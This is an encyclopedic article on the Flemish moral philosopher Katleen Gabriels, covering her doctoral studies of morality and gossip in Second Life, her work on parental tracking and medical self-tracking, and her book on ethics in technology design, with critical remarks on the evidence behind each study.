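# Katleen Gabriels, moral philosopher of computer technology

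## Education and doctoral research on morality in Second Life

Katleen Gabriels (born 1983) is a Flemish moral philosopher who studies how morality and computer technologies affect each other. She is an associate professor at Maastricht University in the Netherlands. According to Maastricht University's *Katleen Gabriels*, her subjects include artificial intelligence, monitoring technologies, virtual reality and the Internet of Things (everyday objects that collect data and exchange it over a network). She publishes conceptual philosophy and studies that combine philosophy with empirical research.

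Gabriels works in computer ethics, the study of the moral questions that the design and use of computer technology raise. She studies what she calls mutual shaping, the idea that moral values enter the design of a technology and that using the technology changes moral values in turn. In *My trap is that I find too many things interesting* (2021), an interview in Observant, the Maastricht university newspaper, she gave an example of values entering a design. The Dutch tax office had wrongly classed thousands of parents as frauds with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm, which, she said, was more likely to flag people with dual nationality or an exotic-sounding name. Her doctoral research dealt mostly with how using technology affects moral values, and with what people come to regard as right or wrong in the virtual world Second Life.

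### From philology to moral philosophy

Gabriels took degrees in Germanic Philology at KU Leuven and then in Moral Sciences, a programme in moral philosophy, at Ghent University. researchportal.be's *Katleen Gabriels* dates her two master's degrees to 2005 and 2009. Her Ghent studies included an Erasmus exchange at the University of Helsinki, according to FASoS Weekly's *Introducing*. She worked on her doctorate at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) from 2009 to 2014.

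Gabriels had planned to become a journalist. The online world Second Life was very popular during her master's in Ghent, and she wondered who people become when they can be anyone and what determines the norms of such a place. She wrote her master's thesis on it. When a doctoral position on the same subject later came up at the VUB, she took it. She told Observant that she ended up in research purely by coincidence.

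The American company Linden Lab launched Second Life in 2003. It is a social virtual world, an online three-dimensional environment where people meet through avatars, the figures that represent them on screen. It has no set goals, so its users, known as residents, decide what to do there. They go dancing, start love affairs, build houses and run shops. Linden Lab supplies the software and the residents make most of the objects, which they can sell for Linden dollars, a currency they can exchange for ordinary money. Residents can therefore lose friends, a reputation or an income there.

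### The question of the dissertation

Gabriels's dissertation, *Who's afraid of virtuality?*, examined the moral status of social virtual worlds, with Second Life as its example. The question of moral status here is whether conduct in such a world is a moral matter at all. *Why be Moral in a Virtual World?* sets out a sceptical argument that it is not. According to this argument, moral requirements presuppose the ability to act. Avatars have no real bodies, and the people who control them are not truly embodied in the virtual world, so nobody truly acts or has duties there. On this view, a resident who deceives another has done nothing wrong, at least within Second Life.

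A research project at Vrije Universiteit Brussel from 2009 to 2012, almost the same years as Gabriels's doctorate, framed the issue so that fieldwork could address it. Its main question, according to the university, was how far moral practices in virtual and "real" worlds are continuous, and with what ethical consequences. The project combined descriptive ethics, which maps the morals people actually hold, with normative ethics, which concerns how people ought to act. It did so in response to a familiar complaint about applied ethics, that fundamental theory is too abstract to guide decisions in a particular social setting.

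In her 2014 conference paper on method, *Addressing the Interplay Between Virtual and Actual Experiences*, Gabriels takes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer the idea that a moral culture also consists of how people explain and justify what they do. A philosopher who wants to know the morality of Second Life therefore has to listen to its residents, which she did in 2012 and 2013. If residents condemn something, that is evidence about their morality, but deciding whether they are right to condemn it requires a further argument.

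### Cheating in Second Life and in real life

Before the fieldwork, Gabriels had approached the question with an experiment on infidelity. It drew on the "media equation" of Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who argued in 1996 that people treat computers and other media as if they were real people and places, because the human brain evolved in a world where anything that looked like a person was a person. If that holds, betrayal in Second Life should hurt about as much as betrayal offline. Gabriels and Karolien Poels, a communication scientist at the University of Antwerp, expected this effect only in people who regularly spend time in the virtual world.

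*Morality in Virtual Worlds*, an early conference paper by Gabriels and Poels, describes an online study of 330 adults, 162 of whom were Second Life residents. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two short scenarios to read. In both, the reader has been in a serious relationship for a year and has just discovered that their partner cheated repeatedly over the past few months. In one version, the partner is a fellow resident and the relationship is virtual. Participants then rated their emotions on a five-point scale. The researchers call the design a quasi-experiment because they could not assign who was a resident.

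| Emotion | Residents, Second Life scenario | Residents, real-life scenario | Non-residents, Second Life scenario | Non-residents, real-life scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 4.04 | 4.30 | 3.44 | 4.49 |
| Betrayed | 3.93 | 4.21 | 3.40 | 4.47 |
| Angry | 3.65 | 4.02 | 3.37 | 4.03 |
| Jealous | 3.00 | 3.12 | 2.55 | 3.34 |
| Indifferent | 1.42 | 1.51 | 1.98 | 1.31 |

The differences between the scenarios in this table are all statistically significant for non-residents (p < .001), but none are for residents. A test across all fourteen emotions in the analysis also showed a significant difference only for non-residents. Gabriels and Poels concluded that the emotions were equally strong in both settings for residents.

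The results don't fully support that conclusion, because not finding a difference doesn't show that there is none. Residents rated their anger 0.37 points lower in the Second Life scenario, which was not statistically significant, while a 0.41-point difference in shame among non-residents was. A larger sample might have revealed a modest difference among residents too. Non-residents also had a harder task, because for the virtual scenario they had to imagine both spending hours a day in Second Life and being betrayed by someone there. Their milder reactions may partly reflect the difficulty of imagining that life.

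Recruitment is another weak point. The researchers shared the link through Second Life itself, blogs, forums, Facebook and email, and relied on snowball sampling, in which participants pass the invitation on to others. People who read blogs about Second Life are probably fonder of it than most residents. Foster (2011) later designed a quasi-random sampling frame for Second Life and surveyed 297 residents, so a more representative test was possible.

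*Morality and involvement in social virtual worlds* (Gabriels, Poels and Braeckman, 2014), published in *New Media & Society*, is based on two quasi-experiments. Residents reported equally intense moral emotions about Second Life and real life, while non-residents reported weaker ones about Second Life. Among residents, involvement in Second Life significantly affected their emotions about being cheated on there, and Gabriels and colleagues inferred that the media equation depends on involvement.

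This counts against the simplest version of the theory. Residents and non-residents have the same evolved brains, so an automatic response to anything lifelike should have appeared in both groups. It seems more likely that people care about a virtual betrayal because they have put time and feeling into the relationship, much as they would outside. The studies don't establish whether deep involvement leads to strong feelings about online relationships, since people who already have those feelings may be the ones who become deeply involved. Also, all the participants reported what they would feel about an imagined affair. The studies don't settle whether virtual infidelity is wrong, but they make it hard to say that nothing is at stake for the person deceived.

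### Ranking 28 scenarios

Rating scales measure how strongly people react but give little insight into why, so Gabriels turned to face-to-face interviews with residents who had been active for several years. She gave them 28 hypothetical, morally charged situations in Second Life and asked them to rank these from most unacceptable to most acceptable while reasoning aloud. She also wanted to learn which of the situations they had experienced themselves, as victim, harm-doer or witness, and how far Second Life's technical features influenced their judgments. She first presented the study in a conference paper, *'Virtual' Morality* (2012), and then in a journal article, *The Un/Acceptability of Virtual Moral Practices* (2013).

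The residents agreed that six of the scenarios were unacceptable. They considered these as problematic in Second Life as outside it, and defended this view with principles from ordinary life. They agreed that seven others were acceptable because these were typical features of Second Life and the residents saw no moral issue in them. They reached no consensus on the remaining fifteen.

The seven acceptable cases are perhaps the most interesting for the idea of mutual shaping. Gabriels had chosen them as morally charged, but experienced users did not see them that way, because the software makes such things routine. This fits the claim that using a technology changes moral views, but it does not show a change, because her interviewees had already been residents for years. Some may have held the same views on their first day, and users who were bothered by these things may have already left.

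The proportions also deserve little weight. Gabriels wrote the 28 scenarios, and a different set could have produced more or fewer points of agreement. People who reason aloud in front of an ethicist may also give more principled answers than they act on. The interviews support a more limited conclusion, that residents applied ordinary moral principles to some conduct in Second Life but not all of it, and often disagreed about where those principles applied.

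### Gossip as a regulator

Hypothetical cases don't show how residents deal with actual offenders. Someone who cheats a neighbour in Second Life can return the next day with a new avatar and name. Gabriels and Charlotte De Backer, a communication scholar at Antwerp, asked how moral life is regulated under such conditions, and whether gossip serves the same function there as in villages and offices.

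Gabriels and De Backer's *Virtual Gossip* (2016), an article in *Computers in Human Behavior*, draws on a year of what they call hybrid ethnography, in which the researcher follows the same people inside and outside the virtual world. After a pilot with two focus groups and four interviews, Gabriels worked with a core sample of twenty residents, eleven men and nine women, born between 1943 and 1985. She questioned five more whom she met only in Second Life. She attended events there as an avatar, interviewed people by chat and Skype, and visited residents at home. The recorded face-to-face interviews lasted between 85 and 200 minutes. She later checked her general findings by discussing them with the participants.

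One of the gossip's four uses was to teach newcomers the local norms, which they learned by hearing whom others mocked or condemned. Residents disapproved of avatars that looked like "Barbie", of pregnant avatars and above all of child avatars, which some linked to paedophilia. Even the choice of a dance could start gossip, because an avatar dances only when its owner clicks on a scripted object, so a lewd dance is deliberate.

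Gossip was also a means of control and punishment. One club owner asked around about new deejays' punctuality before working with them. Another had agreed with other venue owners to put the latest troublemaker's name in his profile so that they could all be on guard. Residents with powerful friends had offenders banned from several places at once. Some people used gossip to damage rivals, and a popular blogger had to write a long post to rebut a rumour that she was really a man. Other gossip was just for fun, as when two friends chatted with men in public while giggling about them in private messages.

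Most of this would be familiar in a small town. The main difference Gabriels and De Backer found was in the tools. Residents saved chat logs and took screenshots, sometimes for long periods, until they had enough evidence against someone. They created second avatars to eavesdrop, and they published evidence on blogs, where many more people could read it. But a victim of rumours could leave Second Life altogether, while leaving a town is harder.

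Stoup and Long had doubted that negative gossip could have much force in Second Life, because residents can start again with a new avatar and care little about their reputations there. Gabriels and De Backer replied that these doubts had no empirical basis and that their own informants cared a good deal. The reply is fair for these informants, but they were unusually committed, and Stoup and Long could still be right about casual visitors. All but one of the informants had met virtual friends face to face, and eight had an actual love relationship with someone they had met in Second Life. All twenty had first logged in between 2005 and 2008. Those years largely coincide with the boom, which Frömming's *Entangled Realities in Virtuality* dates to 2006 to 2008, before Second Life began to shrink. So by 2012 Gabriels was talking to people who had stayed when many others had gone. They had reputations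 and friendships to protect, and the linguist Lynn Cherny had argued in 1999 that gossip works best in close communities whose members keep a persistent identity.

The article acknowledges that its sample is too small to generalise from, that its findings may not apply to virtual worlds with a different design, and that researchers cannot see most gossip because it takes place in private messages. There is rich evidence that residents used gossip to police each other, but nobody measured whether it made people behave better, and persistent troublemakers could always return under a new name. Gossip also enforced some norms that a philosopher would not defend as moral. Much of the contempt for "average" residents, who spent their money on clothes and took their romances seriously, looks like snobbery.

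### Back to virtuality after Meta

Gabriels later studied self-tracking and AI. She returned to virtual worlds after Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 and announced plans for a "metaverse" combining virtual, augmented and physical reality. The press reacted with a mixture of astonishment and rejection, which reminded her of the coverage of Second Life in 2007. In *Theoretical Underpinnings of Virtual Reality* (2023), a short paper for a computer ethics conference in Chicago, she sorted the older literature on what "virtual" means into seven theories.

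Several theories set the virtual against the real. The first treats the virtual as a separate realm where people escape social, moral and legal constraints, the second as a threshold experience that changes real life for the better, and the third as an illusion that competes with reality. A fourth sees it as an enrichment, though some of its supporters want the virtual and the real to merge completely. A fifth treats the two as equal, on the grounds that reality is itself a construct and a matter of perception. The sixth, which grew out of empirical studies, describes them as hybrid because virtual life is embedded in other social spaces and the two influence each other. The last instead contrasts the virtual with the actual, and the real with the possible, so a friendship in Second Life can be both virtual and real.

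Her own fieldwork belongs with the sixth theory, and she borrowed the word "actual" from the seventh. The choice of theory matters for ethics because seeing the virtual as a separate realm, rather than as part of ordinary social life, gives people a reason to excuse what happens there.

The paper also distinguishes four senses of virtuality: its relation to actuality, the user's embodied experience, a culture that virtual technologies have helped to form, and the technologies themselves. Gabriels proposed using these to compare Second Life with Meta's Horizon Worlds, where people also meet as avatars. She named a few similarities, such as that users can build things and companies open virtual offices, but left the full comparison to a later version. She also left to that version a discussion of how relevant the seven theories still are, since they come mainly from books of the 1990s and early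 2000s.

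## Research on monitoring technology in Brussels and Eindhoven, 2014 to 2018

After her doctorate, Gabriels shifted her research from a virtual world to devices that are always connected. She stayed at the VUB as a postdoctoral researcher from 2014 to 2017 and was a visiting researcher at the University of Vienna in 2016. The 4TU Centre for Ethics and Technology also lists her as professor ad interim at the VUB in 2016 and 2017. In April 2017 she became an assistant professor at Eindhoven University of Technology, where she worked until December 2018.

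### Continuous connection

Gabriels began her postdoctoral project in January 2014. According to researchportal.be's *Technical vs. moral proximity. The 'hidden morality' of 'continuous connectivity'*, the project started from the idea that smartphones and apps keep people constantly connected to each other, mostly without their noticing. Gabriels asked how this affects the moral relations between them.

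Moral philosophers have long discussed whether people owe more to those near them than to those far away. Phones complicate the idea of nearness, because a mother at work can see on a screen that her son has left school but not whether he is upset. Gabriels planned to revise the older notions of moral distance and proximity for such cases and build an ethical framework from them.

Much of this work concerned the Internet of Things. Gabriels's first book, *Onlife* (2016), illustrates it with an imagined morning in 2020. An alarm clock sets itself by the owner's digital calendar, allows for traffic jams and uses mattress sensors to find a good moment in the sleep cycle. If the first meeting is cancelled because a colleague is ill, the alarm rings later. The clock also works with the heating and the coffee machine. Shops already sold most of this equipment in 2016. Such objects search their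 data for patterns without human intervention, and people easily forget that they record anything because they look like ordinary household goods.

Wristbands that count steps and measure heart rate belong to the same network. If two people link their wristbands, one can see how well the other sleeps and perhaps guess when she is having sex. Few friends or neighbours would otherwise know such things, and knowing them may not bring people closer.

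### Parents who track their children

Gabriels examines parents' use of what she calls other-tracking apps in *I keep a close watch on this child of mine* (2016), an article in *Ethics and Information Technology*. These apps show one person where another is. She accepts that parents may well install them with good intentions, to keep caring for a child who is out of sight, but she worries that they mistake control for care.

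Gabriels argues that a parent can be too close to a child as well as too distant, and she calls excessive closeness "over-proximity". In her view, respecting a child requires a critical distance that protects the child's autonomy, privacy and "heterogeneity". She later linked heterogeneity to the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom another person is always radically different from oneself. A parent who tracks a child's location all afternoon leaves the child little room to choose what to share and what to keep private.

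This argument is stronger for teenagers than for small children. A sixteen-year-old needs some unobserved time to learn to act without supervision, but hardly anyone thinks a toddler is entitled to it in a park. Tracking can also give a child more freedom, if a parent who can check the map permits a bicycle trip they would otherwise forbid. Gabriels's distinction between control and care allows for that case, but the moral verdict then depends on how a family uses the app. Only empirical research could establish how often families use it for control and how often for care.

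Soon after the article appeared, the Dutch daily de Volkskrant interviewed her about it for its website, in October 2016. VUB lists the interview as *Veiligheidscultuur rondom kinderen slaat te ver door* (2016), roughly "The safety culture around children is going too far". Andra Siibak later used Gabriels's phrase "virtual togetherness" in a chapter for the OECD to describe what thousands of apps offer anxious parents.

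Parental tracking has since become common. Hertog and colleagues cite estimates that around 40 to 50% of parents in the United Kingdom and the United States use location tracking. In *Tracking Teens*, a study of 525 Dutch pairs of parents and adolescents, 99.6% of the parents tracked at least one of location, school activities and finances. That figure includes parents who tracked only school activities, so it doesn't measure location tracking alone. Gabriels returned to the subject in 2025 with her project Moral Monitoring.

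### *Onlife*

The Flemish publisher Lannoo brought out *Onlife* in Dutch for general readers. One of its eight chapters, "Big Mother", is about insecure parents, monitored children and shrewd marketers. Others cover selfies, health apps and work. The title comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who uses "onlife" to mean the complete interweaving of online and offline experience.

Gabriels wanted a public debate because she thought academic warnings had spread far too slowly. James Moor, a philosopher of computing, had pointed out in 1985 that computers work invisibly, so someone can program them to spy on users or take their data unnoticed. In Maastricht University's *Algorithm and Blues*, Gabriels said that such concerns reached the mainstream only when Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence, and then with the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy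 that exploited Facebook users' data for political campaigns.

The book's best-known claim is probably that logging out has become an illusion. Parents post ultrasound pictures on Facebook before a birth, and some Flemish graves carry codes that visitors can scan to find the dead person's social media profiles. Between birth and death, connected devices record people even at home, and Gabriels points out that buying a device doesn't make someone the owner of all the data it generates. She argues that companies' ability to reuse those data endlessly undermines informed consent, because nobody can give informed permission for a use that no one has yet decided on.

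She describes a "paradox of openness": companies profit when consumers become more transparent, yet the companies themselves ought to be more open about their intentions. Her example is Volkswagen, whose software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and made it appear cleaner than it was. The case illustrates Moor's point about invisibility well, but it has less to do with the Internet of Things, since the deception didn't require a connection to anything. It supports the case for inspecting software in general.

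Search engines raise a similar problem. Many people think the first results are the most reliable, although the order depends on developers' choices, users' search histories and companies' efforts to rank higher. Gabriels cites an experiment in which a manipulated order of results moved undecided voters towards one candidate. The experiment shows that a search engine could influence voters, but not that one has changed the outcome of an election.

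Individuals share the blame with companies. Ex-lovers publish intimate images, teenagers film their bullying, and care staff have posted embarrassing photographs of elderly people with dementia in a Facebook group. Gabriels's remedy is disobedience and *mondigheid*, the ability to speak up and judge for oneself. She doesn't want to return to an idyllic past, which she says never existed, and she lists email and online banking among the conveniences of her own day.

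This remedy is in some tension with the diagnosis. If nobody can log out, a well-informed person who reads the terms of use and chooses good passwords still can't do much about a neighbour's camera or a company's hidden algorithm. Gabriels also demands more openness from companies and governments, which fits her diagnosis better than advice to individuals does. The book won the Liberales Book of the Year award for 2016, according to Maastricht University.

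### Twelve doctors on self-tracking

While writing *Onlife*, Gabriels also interviewed doctors about self-tracking, the recording of data about one's own body or behaviour. She worked with Tania Moerenhout, a researcher at Ghent University and part-time general practitioner (GP). *Exploring Entertainment Medicine and Professionalization of Self-Care* (Gabriels and Moerenhout, 2018) reports on their twelve interviews with seven GPs and five cardiologists in Flanders between November 2015 and November 2016.

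They distinguish classic from digital self-tracking by who starts it and who sees the data, and they treat the difference as one of degree. Classic tracking typically begins when a doctor asks a patient to take readings at home, for instance with a blood-pressure meter, and the patient brings the results back on paper. With digital tracking, users usually start on their own initiative, using internet-connected apps or wristbands that manufacturers design for sharing data.

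The interviews lasted between 38 and 105 minutes. The GPs first discussed blood-pressure, glucose and oxygen meters, then looked at five examples of apps, and finally imagined their practice ten years later. They knew classic tracking well but had little experience with digital tracking. After the seventh interview produced no new themes, the researchers turned to cardiologists, who were used to remotely monitoring patients' implanted pacemakers and defibrillators.

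The analysis had three phases. First the researchers attached codes, or short labels, to words and phrases in the transcripts. They took some codes from the literature and their research questions, and others from the doctors' remarks. Moerenhout and Gabriels both coded the first interview and discussed it until they agreed. Moerenhout then coded the rest, and Gabriels independently coded three of these as a check. In the second phase the researchers looked for patterns among the codes, and in the third they connected the resulting themes with existing research. Seven of the doctors read a draft and agreed with the findings.

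The first of the four themes was the patient as health manager. The doctors thought home measurement gives patients a sense of control, but they disagreed about how much control patients should have. One GP feared patients would "play doctor" and change their own doses of blood-pressure pills. A cardiologist saw no major problem with this, provided patients stayed within limits, because people with diabetes already adjust their medication to their daily readings. The doctors expected tracking to reassure some anxious patients, but most also feared it would cause distress.

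Health obsession was the second theme. Nine of the twelve said that the patients who start tracking on their own are mostly healthy already. One GP called this a Matthew effect, after the pattern by which the rich get richer, because the people who should measure themselves don't. The same GP spoke of "entertainment medicine", a term Gabriels and Moerenhout use for tracking that may be fun or motivating but serves no medical need and produces data more relevant to fitness than to medicine. Some doctors were more hopeful and thought that a small group of early users could open the way for everyone else.

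The third theme, information management, covered the quality and meaning of the data. A cardiologist had lent a phone system for measuring heart rhythm to an acquaintance with a healthy heart. Late one Saturday evening, the cardiologist received an abnormal reading by email. The acquaintance was at a reception and had let another guest, who had a rhythm disorder, try the phone. A doctor who changed a treatment based on such a reading could do harm.

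The last theme was the doctor's changing role. One GP pointed out that she would be responsible for any data she received, but not for data that never reached her. A cardiologist said that home monitoring already required attention around the clock and that her hospital needed more staff for it. Another GP looked forward to seeing two weeks of readings before visiting a chronic patient. None of them worried about losing authority.

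Gabriels and Moerenhout call the broader development the professionalisation of self-care. As people acquire more advanced instruments at home, the boundary between self-care and professional care weakens. The two researchers want doctors to learn to interpret the data and patients to learn to use the devices. A few interviewees preferred to protect patients by limiting their freedom to track themselves. The researchers doubt that this is the answer and suggest rethinking patient autonomy instead, but they do not work out how.

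Five doctors questioned whether measuring leads people to change their behaviour, and the research that Gabriels and Moerenhout cite partly supports their doubts. In a randomised trial, a weight-loss programme worked less well over 24 months when participants also had a wearable device, though they wore it on the upper arm. In a large phone-based study of heart health, only 9.3% of the nearly 49,000 people who consented completed the seven days of observation. Results might still be better with improved devices or with patients who have a medical reason to persist.

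The interviews are good evidence of how the doctors reasoned, but weak evidence about people who track themselves. The study used a small convenience sample with no patients, and the doctors seldom met anyone who had started digital tracking on their own. People who track themselves without trouble have little reason to tell a cardiologist, so the anxious ones were bound to stand out. Much of what the doctors said was also prediction, based on the devices of 2015 and 2016. At the time, they had no lists of approved digital devices, and Belgium did not pay them to follow up self-tracking, except for monitoring implants.

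### Eindhoven and the "quantified other"

By the time the interview study appeared in January 2018, Gabriels was working in Eindhoven, in the Philosophy and Ethics group of the Department of Industrial Engineering and Innovation Sciences. *De nieuwe mens*, a 2018 series on technology in the Flemish newspaper De Morgen, presented her as a lecturer in philosophy and ethics in Eindhoven and one of its regular experts. She also held the VUB's Willy Calewaert Chair in the academic year 2018–2019.

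In December 2018, her last month in Eindhoven, she and the Vienna philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh submitted an article that joined her work on self-tracking to her work on tracking others. The Eindhoven group had commented on earlier versions. *Technologies of the self and other* (Gabriels and Coeckelbergh, 2019) starts from Michel Foucault's "technologies of the self", the techniques people use to understand themselves, such as the letters and notebooks of the Stoics. People who keep a diary start with a blank page and have to pay attention, whereas a fitness app runs in the background and its designers have already decided what counts, for instance 10,000 steps a day.

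Gabriels and Coeckelbergh argue that most self-tracking also involves tracking other people. In 2015 and 2016, thirty employees of the Dutch branch of the property company Colliers volunteered for a one-year experiment. They wore a Fitbit wristband that measured things like stress, heart rate and hours of sitting, and could share the results with colleagues on a dashboard, openly or anonymously. Gabriels and Coeckelbergh use the term "quantified otherness" for the risk that another person becomes an object of examination and competition. The technology brings people too close by exposing what happens inside their bodies, but it also keeps them too far apart because they see each other as scores to beat.

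The Colliers case shows that such exchanges happen at work, but not that they had this effect on the thirty volunteers. According to the article, little is known about the long-term impact on relationships. Its reply to the objection that people can decline is more convincing: friends and employers exert pressure, and the American insurer John Hancock had just announced that it would sell only policies that include self-tracking.

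Gabriels and Coeckelbergh also suggested that designers develop a "less metric" form of self-tracking, aimed at self-knowledge and moral improvement instead of physical performance. They mentioned an existing app, Stoic Meditations, as a step in that direction. They did not test whether people who use such an app reflect more than people who count their steps.

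## Rules for Robots and her part in public debate

Gabriels held the Willy Calewaert Chair in Brussels while she moved from Eindhoven to Maastricht. The chair dates from 1998. According to VUB's *About the chair*, the university runs it with the humanist organisation deMens.nu to examine socially relevant topics and spread liberal humanist thought. The engineering faculty chose Gabriels, who taught future engineers the ethics of technology in lectures that were also open to the public. She began on 22 November 2018 with *Waarom is technologie niet neutraal?* (2018), or "Why is technology not neutral?".

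The chair also required Gabriels to publish a scholarly work in a form of her choice. She told the technology news site Innovation Origins that she chose a book partly because that guaranteed an English translation (*It's utopian to think that people can make infallible AI*, 2019). She wrote out her lectures and extended them for readers who weren't engineers. VUBPress published the book, *Regels voor robots* ("Rules for Robots"), in late 2019. Maastricht University's *Book presentations Katleen Gabriëls in Brussels and Maastricht* announced launches at the Bozar arts centre in Brussels and in a Maastricht bookshop. The summary of the English version, *Conscientious AI* (Gabriels, 2020), recommends it as an introductory textbook for undergraduates.

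The Dutch edition, *Regels voor robots*, was shortlisted for the Hypatia Prize, which goes every two years to the best philosophy book by a woman. *Online-uitreiking Hypatiaprijs 2020*, from SWIP, the society that awards the prize, also lists books by Joke Hermsen and Ingrid Robeyns. Gabriels's book was also longlisted for the Socrates Wisselbeker, a prize for the best philosophy book from the Netherlands and Flanders. Franssen, a philosopher of technology at Delft, independently reviewed the Dutch edition in *Bespreking van Gabriels K* (2020).

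### Values in design and the limits of rules

Gabriels starts from the claim that every product is "made with morality". Designers decide whom a product works for, and that decision can be a moral one even if they don't notice making it. One of her examples is a soap dispenser in a public toilet whose sensor didn't respond to dark skin. In Innovation Origins' *No excuse for a sensor designer who ignores dark skin tones* (2019), the interviewer asked whether this was a matter of ethics or just stupidity, since the designers probably hadn't meant it. Gabriels agreed that they hadn't, but replied that everyone uses public toilets, and that designers who test a product only on people like themselves treat their own bodies as the norm for everyone.

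She said the same of crash-test dummies. The first one modelled on the average European woman dates, by her account, only from 2014, even though women have less muscle in the neck and upper body and get whiplash more easily.

Gabriels accepts that careless designers differ from people who express racial hatred on purpose. She accuses the designers of something closer to negligence, which is fair because testing the soap dispenser with a more varied group would have quickly exposed the fault. The dispenser is weaker evidence that makers' values enter their products, because what the designers overlooked may not be the same as what they valued.

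Her examples from social media fit that claim better because the effect there is deliberate. In Maastricht University's *Rules for robots*, an interview from about 2020, she described designers sitting around a desk working out how to make a product as distracting as possible, through notifications, endless scrolling and autoplaying videos. She calls this "distraction by design". Data can also introduce a bias that no designer chose. Her example is a Google search for "three white teenagers", which returned pages of cheerful stock photos, while "three black teenagers" returned police mugshots.

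Gabriels considers it naive to rely on programming robots with the three laws proposed by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Under these laws, a robot may not harm a human being or let one come to harm, must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. She argues that moral rules depend on context, that even "Thou shalt not kill" has exceptions for self-defence and for soldiers, and that a system that applies rules in a binary way will go wrong somewhere. When the interviewer pointed out that *Rules for Robots* contains no list of rules, she answered that it does contain rules, but mostly for engineers.

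This is a strong argument against short lists of rules and against turning ethics into decision trees, as she says some of her data science students hope to do. It is weaker against systems that learn from examples, since these can respond to differences in context that nobody wrote down as a rule. Her point about biased data matters more for those systems.

### Self-driving cars

Gabriels uses self-driving cars to test the idea of fixed rules. In one case from the book, a car carrying a man and his wife is in an emergency with a bus carrying twenty passengers. Either the car drives into a ravine and the couple die, or the bus ends up there and the twenty die. A car programmed to save as many people as possible would kill its own passengers.

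The case is a version of the trolley dilemma, a thought experiment from the 1960s. A runaway train is heading for five people tied to the track, and someone can flip a switch to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In a second version, the only way to stop the train is to throw a heavy person off a bridge in front of it. One person still dies to save five, but Gabriels notes that fewer people would do this because they would have to kill someone deliberately.

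Gabriels thinks such cases narrow the debate. A car might simply stop, and hardly any motorist has ever had to choose between hitting a young pedestrian and an elderly cyclist. When the interviewer insisted that stopping might be impossible, she said that countries should settle the question together, so that a car doesn't behave differently once it crosses a border.

The rarity of these crashes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With millions of cars on the road, even very unlikely situations will occur, and manufacturers have to decide in advance what a human driver would decide in a panic. Milder versions of the problem arise every day, for instance in how much room a car should leave a cyclist when there is a lorry on the other side.

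Gabriels also points out that people who want to save the greatest number in theory will decide differently if the person who would die is their partner. She takes this as further evidence that the decision depends on context. It is good evidence of how people behave, but it doesn't follow that a car should make the same exception. The manufacturer sells the same software to everyone, and the owner's partner has no better claim to protection than a stranger.

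The Moral Machine, an online experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presents visitors with thirteen scenarios in which a self-driving car is about to crash. Visitors choose who should survive, for example older or younger people. The German code for automated driving forbids cars from choosing on the basis of personal characteristics, and Gabriels endorses this rule without reservation. She added that the Germans had adopted one result from the Moral Machine, that human life takes precedence over animal life. But the German commission reported in 2017, a year before the MIT team published its main results, so the agreement is more likely a coincidence.

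Gabriels supports the German rule, although she otherwise distrusts rules without exceptions. The two positions are compatible if the rule only excludes certain reasons. Under it, a car may not take age or sex into account, but the rule doesn't settle whether the car should save two people or twenty. Gabriels objects to the idea that a list of rules can give the right answer every time, and she can still accept a few firm prohibitions.

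### Fallible makers and reliable machines

In her second argument against the perfect moral machine, Gabriels asks how morally fallible people could make an infallible system. She calls the idea a utopia. In a Maastricht lecture she quoted Immanuel Kant's remark that nothing quite straight can be made from wood as crooked as that of which human beings are made. Her interview with Maastricht University about algorithms addressed whether inconsistent, fallible beings can teach a machine to make better moral decisions than they do.

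Almost certainly, nobody will build an infallible machine, but fallible people often build things that are more reliable than they are. The mathematician Ann Dooms, who wrote a book with Gabriels in 2020, gives an example in *AI als aanjager van verandering*, a report from KVAB, the Flemish academy of sciences. In the nineteenth century, errors in mathematical tables could send ships badly off course. This annoyed Charles Babbage, who invented a machine to do the calculations without human mistakes.

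Gabriels expects machines to outperform people in some fields. She says self-driving cars will reduce accidents caused by drunk drivers and human error. Algorithms already help doctors in some Belgian hospitals diagnose breast cancer, and she believes they will one day be so accurate that it would be immoral not to use them.

In both fields, someone can check the result. A biopsy can confirm or refute a diagnosis, and accident statistics show whether the cars crash less. No comparable test shows whether a car was right to swerve towards one person instead of another. Gabriels's case would be stronger if it rested on this lack of an agreed standard, since fallible people can still build a better calculator or a better driver.

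Even then, it would not rule out a machine that behaves better than most people. On many moral questions, people agree about what is right but still fail to do it, as with drunk driving. A self-driving car avoids that failure without any theory of ethics. Biased data are the best support for her pessimism, because they show how human faults can pass into a machine. But engineers can look for a bias across thousands of decisions and correct it, which is hard to do with a person.

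Some of her comments on AI are now out of date. Around 2020 she said it was amazing at computational tasks such as chess but struggled with language and had hardly any autonomy. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models can complete tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people up to 27 hours, with a success rate of about half.

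She also called much emotion recognition software "untrustworthy bullshit". The interviewer, not Gabriels, said in the same interview that the robot apocalypse is at least a decade away. Bibliotheek.nl's summary of the Dutch edition, *Regels voor robots*, describes self-aware robots with free will as far off and perhaps impossible. AI's ability to complete longer software tasks doesn't refute that, because it doesn't measure awareness.

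### Ethics by design, an oath and the law

If no list of rules can make a machine moral, the people who build it remain responsible. Gabriels therefore argues for ethics by design, which means asking moral questions before and during a technology's design instead of after its launch. She wants compulsory ethics courses for engineers, more varied design teams, and philosophers who think through problems such as privacy with the designers. She says ethicists can teach people how to reflect together, but she doesn't claim that they know the answers.

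Her favourite example of a designer who reflected too late is Tony Fadell, a former Apple engineer who helped design the iPhone. Fadell noticed that his children kept checking their phones at dinner. He realised that he and his colleagues, mostly single, childless people in their twenties, had designed the product for themselves. He has since argued for a kind of Hippocratic oath in which developers swear not to harm society. Gabriels makes the same plea in her book, and told Observant she was especially charmed that developers had come up with the idea themselves.

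She added that an oath isn't enough without adequate government policy, and her account of distraction by design shows why. A doctor who breaks professional rules can lose the licence to practise, but a programmer needs no licence. If a programmer refuses on principle to build endless scrolling, a company that earns its money from users' attention can be expected to give the job to a colleague.

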